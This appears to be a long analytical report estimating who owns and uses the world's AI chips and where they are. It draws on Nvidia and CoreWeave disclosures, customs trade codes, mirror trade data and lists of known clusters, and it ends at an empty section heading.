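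| Period | Data-centre revenue | Hyperscale revenue | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $115.2 billion | $59.9 billion | 52% |
| Year to January 2026 | $193.7 billion | $123.8 billion | 64% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $43.1 billion | 57% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $48.7 billion | 55% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $60.1 billion | 56% |

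The rise in the year to January 2026 fits Epoch AI's finding that hyperscalers were increasing their share of the world's computing power. In 2026, spending by Nvidia's other customers grew faster than spending by hyperscalers, reaching $47.5 billion in the quarter to October, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The hyperscalers' share of all computing power may still have risen, because Google was also receiving many more TPUs.

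Nvidia's Hyperscale category is broader than the five companies in Epoch AI's total. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's chief financial officer said that the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers brought in a little over 50% of data-centre revenue, while the restated accounts put Hyperscale at 68%, a difference of about $10 billion. The category probably includes some very large buyers outside the five, but Nvidia doesn't name them. In the quarter to July 2026, it also moved one company into Hyperscale because of "a change in their business model". Nvidia did not identify the company, but SpaceX would fit, since it began renting out its data centres in 2026.

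The restated figures also raise doubts about Epoch AI's estimate for Meta. Nvidia said that large cloud providers brought in about 50% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2025, when Hyperscale was 59%. If Hyperscale includes all those providers, at most about 9% is left for Meta, compared with Epoch AI's 13%. Rounding might explain part of the gap, or Nvidia may have changed which companies it counts as cloud providers. The effect on Meta's total would be modest. Nvidia sold roughly 8.5 million H100e in 2025, so cutting Meta's share by four points would remove about 340,000 H100e and leave Meta near the bottom of its interval.

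### What the filings leave out

Nvidia's regulatory filings give the percentage of revenue from each of its largest customers without naming them. These are mostly direct customers, including server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro. Nvidia uses purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data to estimate what the final buyers spent, according to the annual report that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia knows far more about its customers than outsiders do, but its statement that hyperscalers bring in about half its revenue presumably rests on the same kind of estimate rather than on a total of invoices to companies such as Microsoft and Meta.

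Neoclouds can be more open, because accelerators are almost their whole business. The largest, CoreWeave, has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. As it prepared to go public in March 2025, it disclosed that it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. That is about 1,470 watts of added capacity for each GPU added in 2024, including its share of the server and other equipment, which is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate for an H100.

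In 2025 CoreWeave reported its power capacity every quarter, but not its number of GPUs. Its capacity reached 850 megawatts by the end of the year. From this, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs installed, or 781,000 H100e, assuming it had bought Nvidia's chips in the same mix as other customers outside China. At typical rental prices, that fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

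The interval around this estimate is only about 3% either way, which is probably too narrow. If CoreWeave had used all the capacity it added in 2025 for Nvidia's B200, the additions would have come to about 600,000 H100e, above the 556,000 at the top of Epoch AI's interval for them. CoreWeave was among the first companies to install the new chips, so its mix could well have been more advanced than the average.

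CoreWeave's filings also leave its main customers unnamed. "Customer A" accounted for 72% of its revenue in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026, when another customer made up 20%. Epoch AI is almost certain that these are Microsoft and OpenAI. No other customer exceeded 10% of that quarter's $2 billion in revenue, so Meta was spending at most $800 million a year at CoreWeave. Meta's contract averages about $2.3 billion a year, so most of the capacity Meta had ordered was probably not yet running.

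Microsoft was renting much of the computing power that the ownership data list under CoreWeave. It also rents chips from other neoclouds and resells access to its own customers. An estimate of the chips Microsoft controls would therefore be larger than an estimate of those it owns.

### Buildings, leases and financing companies

Capital spending is an even less direct guide to chip ownership. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the hyperscalers spent $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue for roughly the same three months was $43 billion, or 28% of that spending. The rest went to other things, including land, buildings, power equipment and other companies' chips. Amazon's spending includes its retail warehouses, and Google's includes data centres full of TPUs, so each company's total gives only a loose upper limit on how many Nvidia chips it bought.

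Press reports can mix the same costs together. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene. Epoch AI says such chips typically cost less than $50,000 each, including networking, which would put the total below $20 billion. The $40 billion might include other equipment or a later expansion. Dividing it by the usual price would give at least 800,000 chips, twice the reported number.

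Leases make it hard to compare companies' chip purchases using their capital spending. Oracle rents its sites and does not start paying until the landlord delivers the finished building, so nearly all its capital spending can go on equipment. A company that builds its own data centres buys fewer chips with the same capital spending.

A technology company can also share ownership with investors through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold and finance one project. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, and Meta's planned Hyperion site will have joint owners. If the vehicle buys the equipment itself, the chips may not appear in the technology company's capital spending. Even a data centre with a single owner may be collateral for a loan, which could give the lender a claim on it if the owner fails to pay.

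Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing equipment at Abilene, while Crusoe and Blue Owl own or part-own the site. OpenAI uses the computers but has no known stake in the site, although it is part of OpenAI's Stargate programme. Epoch AI counts the chips as Oracle's.

### Nvidia's revenue by country

In the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, Nvidia began assigning revenue to countries by customers' headquarters instead of billing location, which shifted billions of dollars of reported revenue between countries. The table compares Nvidia's original figures for the year to January 2025, from Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, with the restated figures reproduced by edgar.tools.

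| Country | By billing location | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Included in "Other" |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

At least $19 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore would have come from companies based in the United States, Taiwan or China, even if Singaporean companies had accounted for everything in the new "Other" row. The Chinese total rose by almost half, which means that Chinese companies had received many of their invoices outside China. This does not show whether the chips went to China.

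The new basis also has distortions. In the year to January 2026, American customers brought in 69% of Nvidia's revenue, Taiwanese customers 20%, Chinese customers 9% and all others 2%. The Taiwanese share mostly reflects where server makers have their head offices. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was attributable to final buyers in the United States and Europe.

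The 2% for the rest of the world is just as misleading. Nvidia attributed about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue, or roughly $29 billion, to "sovereign AI", its marketing term for projects that build AI capacity outside the United States. It named customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main source. But Nvidia's revenue from all customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China was $4.3 billion, so most of the chips for these projects must have passed through direct customers based in those three places.

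Even complete information about final buyers would not locate the chips, because American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad.

### OpenAI, a large user that owns almost nothing

Among the developers in Epoch AI's AI Chip Users, OpenAI is the clearest case because it has disclosed its total capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

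To convert those 1.9 gigawatts into computing power, Epoch AI needs to know which chips OpenAI uses. An H100 uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200 uses about 2,090 watts and is rated 2.53 times as fast. The same capacity could run 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if all were GB200s. OpenAI has not disclosed the mix, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of Nvidia chips as other customers outside China. By the end of 2025, that mix was about three Hopper-generation chips for every two Blackwells, or roughly 945 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.8 million H100e.

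Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. It includes some older, less efficient chips and allows for delays in installation. It also gives a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other overhead, which would leave less power for the computers.

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At rental prices at the time, that implies 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year, with an interval from 1.14 million to 2.41 million. The estimates based on spending and on power agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 and power 384,000. Both methods leave open whether to count the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers. Including them could add up to about 25%.

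In the ownership data, nearly all these chips belong to Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and OpenAI's other suppliers. Nvidia says in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" generated a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words.

Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Between 12 million and 16 million were running worldwide at the time, so these five developers used about two-fifths to half of them. Google DeepMind probably used less than half of Google's running chips. Alphabet, Google's parent, has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning served cloud customers in 2025, and the company also needs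 chips for search, advertising and other products.

Some chips have changed users without changing owners. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 GPUs, and part of Colossus 2. Google, the world's largest owner of AI computing power, has also signed a deal to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

From 2026 onwards, analysts can also no longer assume that Google owns every TPU. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of them from Broadcom, which appeared to be planning 1 gigawatt of these chips for 2026, or roughly 600,000. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10–20% of the TPUs made that year. OpenAI said in October that it plans to buy TPUs too, and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

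## What do customs records show about which countries received the chips?

Customs statistics can show where hardware went even when the buyers' accounts do not. They are especially useful for AI chips because nearly all the advanced ones are packaged in Taiwan (SunMedia, 2026), so most chips in use elsewhere must have left Taiwan at some point. Epoch AI's database AI Chip Imports, released in October 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic production. From these data, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

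In the first half of 2025, the United States took 39% of world imports in the product categories that include AI servers, while China and Hong Kong together took 26%. These shares come from monthly data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026). To estimate computing power from these raw figures, an analyst has to make several corrections, each of which depends on assumptions.

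### The codes that cover AI servers

Traders declare goods under the Harmonized System, an international catalogue of product codes known as HS codes. The first six digits mean the same thing in every country, and countries can add their own digits. No six-digit code covers AI accelerators alone, so economists at the US Federal Reserve added up three broader codes to measure the trade (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026, *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*).

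| HS code | Category | Example from the AI trade | Other goods in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Nvidia's DGX server | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Baseboard of an Nvidia HGX server, which holds and connects the chips | Control and adapter units |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Nvidia's GeForce RTX graphics cards | Computer cases, circuit boards |

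Even the examples include a gaming product, the GeForce card in the last row. The list is still much narrower than the World Trade Organization's list of AI-related goods, which has about 100 product lines and includes raw silicon.

The United States has a ten-digit code for GPUs, but imports under it are far lower than Taiwan's output of Nvidia chips would suggest. De Soyres and colleagues think this is because most GPUs arrive on graphics cards or inside servers. A broader code for bare processors, 8542.31, produces a very different ranking of countries. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses that code and lists Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea as the top importers, with East Asia taking more than half of the world's imports in 2023. These figures show where factories put chips into products, many of which then go elsewhere.

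The three codes in the table also define which goods can fall under a 25% American tariff on some advanced chips, according to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*. The tariff took effect in January 2026 but exempts equipment for American data centres. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that importers therefore paid it on hardly any of the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026.

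### Separating AI servers from ordinary computers

Prices help to tell the goods apart. The average chip that China exports is worth about a dollar, according to James (2026), in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*, while an H100 costs tens of thousands. Complete servers differ less, but still by a large factor. Where a customs office publishes both the value and the number of machines, an analyst can estimate how many were AI servers:

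AI share of machines = (average value − value of an ordinary server) ÷ (value of an AI server − value of an ordinary server)

Suppose a country imports 1,100 servers worth $38 million, or about $34,500 each. If an ordinary server costs $8,000 and an AI server with eight accelerators costs $300,000, the formula gives an AI share of 9%, or 100 machines. If AI servers cost $250,000 instead, the estimate rises to about 121. With ordinary servers at $12,000 and AI servers still at $300,000, it falls to about 86. The average value shows that some of the machines were AI servers, but the number depends on prices that the customs office does not publish.

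The number of machines can also be a poor guide to the number of chips. An Nvidia rack with 72 chips might appear in the records as one machine worth $3 million or as 18 separate trays. For parts, customs offices may publish only a value or a weight, which makes it hard to tell a few expensive boards from many cheap ones.

A cruder method is to compare current trade with trade before the AI boom. In the first half of 2022, world imports under the three codes were $139 billion. Companies bought only about 0.3 million H100e in that whole year, so nearly all of the trade must have been in ordinary computers and parts. Imports reached $272 billion in the first half of 2025. If ordinary trade had stayed at its 2022 level, it would have made up about half of that total, and AI equipment would account for the growth of $133 billion.

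### From dollars to computing power

The table shows the result of this comparison for each country or group in the Federal Reserve's data, next to Epoch AI's estimate. The trade figures for China include Hong Kong.

| Destination | Share of imports, first half of 2025 | Share of import growth since the first half of 2022 | Epoch AI's share of computing power added since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39% | 50% | 72% |
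| China | 26% | 27% | About 10% |
| European Union | 8% | 6% | Part of the remaining 18% |
| Mexico | 6% | 7% | Part of the remaining 18% |
| All others | 21% | 11% | Part of the remaining 18% |

Removing ordinary computers moves the American share closer to Epoch AI's estimate but leaves China's almost unchanged. China's share differs from the estimate partly because China got much less computing power for its money. At the prices in Epoch AI's sales model, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B200s bought more than five times as much computing power as a dollar spent on H20s. If one country bought $10 billion of B200s and another bought $5 billion of H20s, the second would have a third of the imports by value but only 8% of the computing power.

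SunMedia's account of the explorer fits this explanation. It says China has about 18% of the chips but 10% of the computing power, and attributes the difference to export controls and weaker models. Those shares imply that the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

China also exports many computers. In the second quarter of 2025, exports from China and Hong Kong under the three codes were worth about 0.4% of their GDP, or roughly $20 billion, while their imports were $35 billion. An estimate of where chips ended up has to subtract exports and add whatever the country makes for itself:

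chips received = imports + domestic production − exports

Domestic production matters most for China, because customs records don't include Huawei chips that go from Chinese factories to Chinese data centres. Epoch AI's 10% includes the chips that China makes. For Taiwan, the formula is very sensitive to errors because it subtracts one large number from another. If Taiwan made $200 billion of AI hardware and exported $195 billion, it would have kept $5 billion. A 2% error in the export figure would change that remainder by almost 80%.

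If Epoch AI's shares hold for the world total of about 31 million H100e in mid-2026, roughly 22 million would be in the United States, 3 million in China and 5.6 million in all other countries. The American share is growing. SunMedia reports that the United States accounted for 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. If the world added about 11 million H100e in those six months, the American share of everything sold before then was about 69%, below the 75% that Epoch AI had earlier estimated for frontier capacity at the end of 2025.

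If the United States received about 8.6 million H100e in the first half of 2026, Hsiao's import figure of $143.2 billion works out to about $16,700 per H100e. A Blackwell chip costs about $14,600 per H100e, not counting the rest of the server. The two figures are reasonably close, but this is only weak support for the 8.6 million estimate, because the imports include ordinary servers, which raise the cost per H100e, and probably many of Google's TPUs, which lower it.

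Even if the estimates credited the United States with 5% of the world's computing power that belonged in China's total, the United States would still lead, with 67% to China's 15%.

The order of the countries after these two is much less certain, because together they have only 18%. Mexico imported $17 billion under the three codes in the first half of 2025, compared with $22 billion for the European Union, but Mexican factories assemble much of this equipment for American customers. Malaysia also imports a lot. Taiwan sent it $1.87 billion of computer systems in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be up to 50,000 accelerators. But buyers were hurrying to beat an American export rule, and some of the machines may have been ordinary computers or may have been going on to China.

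### Goods that pass through several countries

A country usually records an import under the place where the goods originated and an export under the last destination the exporter knows of. A server that a Mexican factory builds around Taiwanese chips can therefore enter the United States as a Mexican product. In the first half of 2025, American officials attributed only about 44% of imports under the three codes to Taiwan. A search for AI chips in those imports alone would miss the servers assembled in other countries.

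Counting all imports creates the opposite problem. Suppose a Taiwanese company sends a board with eight accelerators, worth $200,000, to a warehouse in Texas. The owner ships the board to Mexico, where a factory builds it into a $300,000 server and sends it back to Texas. These three shipments add $700,000 to world imports, and an analyst who converted that sum into chips would count the same eight accelerators three times. Subtracting exports would give US net imports of $300,000, the value of the server in Texas.

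In the second quarter of 2025, Mexico sent 82% of its exports under the three codes to the United States. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, believes that some AI supply chains cross the border several times (Horwich, 2026, *Much more than microchips*).

The United States now allows companies to sell some advanced chips to China, but a laboratory must first test them on American customs territory, as EMSNow explains. Chips sent there for testing temporarily count as American imports, although their buyers are Chinese.

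Free zones make it harder to follow goods through a trading hub. In these areas, often near ports, companies can store or process goods without paying import duty. Some countries count goods as imports when they enter the zone, and others only when they leave it for the domestic market. Under the second rule, a server could spend months in a warehouse in the zone and then go abroad without appearing in the import statistics. Servers used in a data centre inside the zone could also be missing from those statistics.

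Hong Kong has the opposite effect because the United Nations treats it and mainland China as separate customs territories. A server that goes from Taiwan to Hong Kong and then to Shenzhen can count as two imports. China's total also depends on whether it includes Hong Kong, where roughly 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in November 2026. Those chips would equal about a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI's estimate implies for China in mid-2026.

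Taiwan can be hard to find in international trade data. BACI, a widely used database built from United Nations trade statistics, includes it under "Other Asia", according to World Trade Atlas. Researchers who want precise figures for Taiwan, the main source of AI chips, have to use its own statistics or those of the countries it exports to.

### Comparing two countries' records

Most trade produces two records, one from the exporting country and one from the importing country, which researchers call mirror data. If Taiwan records $10 billion of exports to a country that records only $6 billion of imports from Taiwan, the difference may mean that some goods went elsewhere or that somebody declared them falsely. But American and Taiwanese records for 2024 show that honest trade can produce gaps just as large.

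| HS code | American imports from Taiwan | Taiwanese exports to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $15.9 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 8471.80 | $6.7 billion | $31.8 billion |
| 8473.30 | $25.0 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Total | $47.6 billion | $54.5 billion |

Under code 8471.80, Taiwan recorded $25 billion more in exports to the United States than the United States recorded in imports from Taiwan. Most of the difference shows up in American imports under 8473.30, presumably because Taiwanese officials classify many boards as computer units and American officials classify the same boards as parts. Adding the three codes together reduces the gap to $6.9 billion.

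The classification problem also changes over time. In July 2025 the two countries' totals were within 3% of each other, at about $13 billion, but the United States recorded $8.9 billion of its imports under 8471.50, while Taiwan recorded only $3.9 billion of its exports under that code. Counting complete servers by that code alone would give more than twice as many from the American records as from the Taiwanese ones.

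Two countries' records can still differ when both use the same codes. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sells ten servers for $3 million to a distributor with a warehouse in a free zone in Panama. A month later, the distributor sells them to a data centre in Chile, and shipping and the distributor's profit bring their value on arrival to $3.3 million. Assume that Panama does not count goods that stay in the free zone.

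| Trade | Exporter's record | Importer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Panama | $3 million | Nothing |
| Panama to Chile | Nothing | Nothing, because Chile lists Taiwan as the origin |
| Taiwan to Chile | Nothing | $3.3 million |

Although everyone has followed the rules, Taiwan's exports to Panama seem to have disappeared, and Chile seems to have received servers that Taiwan never sent. If the servers had left Taiwan in December and reached Chile in January, the two records would also fall in different years. The gap Juniewicz found in server trade between Malaysia and China is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it cannot prove smuggling by itself.

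Mirror data are most informative when a researcher can rule out ordinary explanations for a gap between one country's reported exports and another's reported imports. A gap that opens suddenly after a new export control, in goods with a high value per unit, is more suspicious than one that has existed for years. Adding related product codes together and comparing records over a longer period removes many differences in classification and timing. Tracing goods through a hub also requires that hub's records of re-exports, which are goods that enter a country and leave again without much change.

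### Two tests of the method

*Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) tests how much the choice of product codes affects figures for American imports. Waugh used a large language model to sort more than 18,000 ten-digit codes by their relevance to building and running AI infrastructure. The model classified 645 as highly relevant, including codes for cooling equipment and refined copper. Results were similar with different instructions to the model and with a coarser method that did not use a language model.

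Imports of AI-related products grew by 73% between 2023 and 2025, while other imports grew by 3%. The two groups followed nearly the same trend until early 2024. This supports the rough method of counting import growth since the boom began as AI equipment, at least for the United States. The evidence is weaker for countries whose ordinary computer trade changed for other reasons.

Waugh's broad list is less useful for locating accelerators. Mexico and Taiwan each supply about a quarter of the American imports on it, but Mexico's share includes a lot of electrical, cooling and networking equipment. GPUs, processors and memory make up only about half of the total, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). A country could import large amounts of the other goods for data centres that don't have any accelerators yet.

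Published estimates of American imports of AI-related goods also disagree. Horwich puts them at $379 billion in 2025, while Waugh says they made up 23% of all imports. Since the United States imports more than $3 trillion of goods a year, 23% would be at least $690 billion. The growth rates are a safer guide than either total until someone explains the difference.

A more basic problem with chip trade data is that customs offices classify a finished product without recording the chips inside it, as Miller (2025) points out in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. Miller estimates that the United States used about $156 billion of chips in 2024. It made about $68 billion itself and reported imports of only $40 billion, so around $50 billion of chips must have entered inside phones, computers and other goods.

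Some of the reported imports were chips that American companies had made in the United States, sent to countries such as Malaysia and Mexico for packaging, and brought back. Vietnam imports more chips than the United States does, mostly to package them or put them into devices for export.

Miller's criticism applies strongly to codes for bare chips but less to the three codes for servers and parts, which cover most AI accelerators as data centres buy them. But customs offices do not record how many accelerators each server contains. Miller's estimate of the hidden imports may be too low because it assumes that the United States uses a quarter of the world's chips, in line with its share of the world economy. Epoch AI estimates that the US share of AI accelerators is almost three times as high.

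### What a customs record leaves out

Trade statistics usually give the country that received the chips, but not the address of the data centre. Servers trucked from Virginia to Texas don't pass through customs. Within the European Union, a server that clears customs in Rotterdam can go on to Germany without another customs declaration, so it may appear in the Dutch import figures while it runs in Frankfurt.

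Records of individual shipments can be more specific because they may name the importer. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, says that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. The group could not establish who ultimately controls Megaspeed, which may have ties to China. The group's wider study of diverted chips covered six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, so it would have missed any that traders described as computer parts.

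Import totals for Malaysia do not separate Malaysian companies from buyers in Malaysia whose parent companies have their headquarters in China. The difference matters for export approval because the United States by default refuses licences for advanced chips to buyers with such parents, even if the buyers are in another country, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Customs statistics also describe a chip's arrival, so they become outdated when the chip moves again without a declaration, as happens with smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents have been smuggled into China. Counting these chips in the countries that first imported them would understate China's share of the world's computing power in mid-2026 by about two percentage points.

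## How much of the world's stock do lists of known clusters capture?

Lists of known clusters are compiled site by site, unlike customs records. A cluster is a large group of AI chips that one organisation runs in one place, often as a single machine. The best-documented public list, which Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI computing power in March 2025. The United States had about 75% of the computing power on the list and China about 15%.

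Those shares could be right even though the list misses most of the world's chips, as long as it misses the same fraction in every country. That fraction probably varies, although some of the errors offset each other.

### From web pages to a list

Pilz's team ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day steps, and also searched country by country. The searches found more than 20,000 websites. A language model extracted the name of every cluster and any chip counts. The team merged repeated mentions, which left about 2,500 candidates, and researchers checked these by hand. They added systems from a GPU rental site, from papers about AI models and from the Top500, a long-running ranking of supercomputers. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for clusters in China and Hong Kong.

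The Top500 list of supercomputers is not enough by itself to track AI computing power, because owners choose whether to enter their machines and the list ranks them on high-precision calculations that AI hardly uses. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score similarly on these calculations, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast at the 8-bit calculations common in AI.

To be listed, a cluster had to be on a single campus and, when it started running, have at least 1% of the performance of the largest known cluster. This minimum was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, when xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips. For clusters built after 2024, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) sets a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100e. Under the 1% rule, the minimum would now be almost 15,000, because the largest site in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, Colossus 2, has about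 1.5 million H100e.

Each record has fields for the cluster's chips, performance, owner, location, power and cost. It also has a status, such as existing or planned, and a rating of how certain the researchers are that the cluster exists roughly as described. The team used these fields to decide which entries to analyse.

| Step | Entries |
|---|---|
| Collected | 825 |
| Too small, or otherwise outside the definition | −99 |
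| Possible duplicates | −92 |
| Not clearly on a single campus | −36 |
| Existence rated less than "likely" | −15 |
| Planned but not yet running | −113 |
| Analysed | 470 |

These rules tend to leave chips out. The team flagged an entry as a possible duplicate if it thought there was more than a 25% chance that the cluster was already on the list, so some of the 92 entries were probably separate clusters. It also left out 30,000 H20s that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably owns, because they might not all be in one place.

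Skipping the filters can cause a much larger error in the other direction, because the count then includes planned clusters. These would contain 920,000 H100s, more than the 830,000 H100s and H200s in the clusters already running. Expansions can also inflate the total, because Epoch AI creates a new record when a cluster's performance grows by more than 20% or when its owner replaces most of the chips. A cluster that grows from 100,000 chips to 200,000 therefore has two records, and adding them gives 300,000.

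### The American and Chinese totals

In March 2025, the running clusters on the list had 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. The United States had almost eight times as many as China, while the shares of 75% and 15% imply five times as many. The ratios differ because the shares compare 16-bit speeds. To calculate H100e, the study divided each cluster's highest available speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed. A cluster with only a 16-bit rating therefore gets half as many H100e as it would in a 16-bit comparison. By 16-bit speed, the Chinese clusters equal about 190,000 H100s.

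A single machine can also change the countries' recorded shares. Without Colossus, the American share would be about 70% and the Chinese share about 19%. China's recorded share rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022, but the study could not determine whether that rise was real or an effect of patchy data.

### Estimating what is missing

Pilz and colleagues estimated the coverage of their list by comparing it with public reports of chip production and of each company's chip purchases.

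| Chip or company | Public estimate, to the end of 2024 | On the list | Coverage according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 series | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | None | 0% |
| Google TPUs | More than 4 million | 95,000 | Under 4% |
| Meta | 350,000 H100s | 149,000 | 43% |
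| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 H100s | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 H100s | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 Hopper chips | 8,000 | 3% |
| Amazon | 200,000 H100s | None | 0% |

Coverage was 9–12% across all chip types and 14–16% across eight large companies. The public estimates are rough. The TPU figure, for example, is based on a report of 2 million for 2023 and an assumption that 2024 added the same number. Some of the percentages are also slightly off, since 830,000 is 18–33% of the estimated H100s and H200s, not 20–37%.

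Amazon's figure depends on how strictly one applies the single-campus rule. Amazon announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023 but did not say whether each was on one campus, so the study left them out. Counting one of them would raise Amazon's coverage to 10%, the figure in Epoch AI's documentation.

TPUs make up about a third of the estimated number of chips, and hardly any are on the list. Excluding them raises coverage to 12–20%. Coverage is probably also higher when measured by computing power than by number of chips, because most TPUs made before 2025 were much weaker than an H100.

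Epoch AI's later estimates of chip sales also put the list's coverage within the study's range. By those estimates, cumulative sales were about 12 million H100e in mid-2025. If the total had been growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did afterwards, it was about 9.4 million in March 2025. Roughly 7.4 million of those were running if installation took a quarter. The list had a little over 1 million, or about 11% of the total sold and 14% of the total running.

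Coverage was better for the best-known clusters. The list included a cluster that the developer used, or could plausibly have used, for about half of the 25 largest known training runs, but official sources confirmed the match for only a third.

According to its *AI data centers*, Epoch AI last updated the list in March 2026 and has since replaced it with a database of large sites that relies heavily on satellite images. That database covered about 27% of the world's running AI computing power in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). By 3 December, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The database accepts smaller sites outside the United States to improve its geographical balance, so it is a poor basis for calculating each country's share.

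### How uneven coverage distorts the shares

The effect of uneven coverage on a comparison between countries A and B is simple to write down:

recorded ratio of A to B = true ratio × (coverage of A ÷ coverage of B)

If a list of known clusters covers the same share of the chips in two countries, it gives the correct ratio between their stocks, even if that share is only 10%. But suppose countries A and B each have the equivalent of 1 million H100s. Companies in A announce their clusters in English and build a few very large ones, so the list covers 20% of A's stock. Companies in B say little and spread their chips over more sites, so the list covers 5% of B's. The list would then show four times as much computing power in A as in B, although their stocks are equal.

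| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True stock | 1 million | 1 million |
| Coverage | 20% | 5% |
| Recorded stock | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Recorded share | 80% | 20% |
| Recorded stock ÷ average coverage of 12.5% | 1.6 million | 400,000 |

The last row scales both countries up by the average coverage. This gives the correct total of 2 million, but A still seems to have four times as much as B. A chart in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* similarly suggests that each country's true capacity is probably 5–10 times the recorded figure. This approach works only if coverage is similar across countries.

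Coverage varies partly because some companies gain more from publicity than others. Nvidia and AMD benefit from announcing their customers' clusters, because the news attracts other buyers. Google had less to gain because it had no outside buyers for its TPUs at the time, and large cloud companies may prefer that competitors not know what they have. When these companies do publish something, they usually describe their biggest clusters. Governments tend to be more open about theirs, so private companies' true share is probably higher than the 80% on the list.

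The team searched mainly in English and Chinese, so it could easily have missed a Korean or Arabic announcement that no English website picked up. The size threshold also affects countries differently. Under the current rule, a country with one cluster of 20,000 H100s has all of them counted, while a country with 20 clusters of 900 each has none counted, although it has almost as many chips. Operators that small are hard to count by any method.

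Epoch AI nevertheless describes the distribution on the list as "broadly representative". Its estimates from customs records partly support this. They put 72% of computing power in the United States, about 10% in China and 18% in other countries. China's share of the list, measured in H100e, is also about 10%. But the other countries have only about 10% of the list's 16-bit performance, so the list probably misses a larger fraction of their chips than of American ones. The comparison is loose because the customs estimates are more than a year newer than the list.

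The close match for China may be partly luck. The list misses nearly all of Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips, most of which are probably in the United States, and nearly all the H20s that Nvidia made for China. These omissions push the two countries' shares in opposite directions, but they don't offset each other in a ranking of companies or chip types, and the study avoids making such a ranking from its data.

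### The Chinese entries

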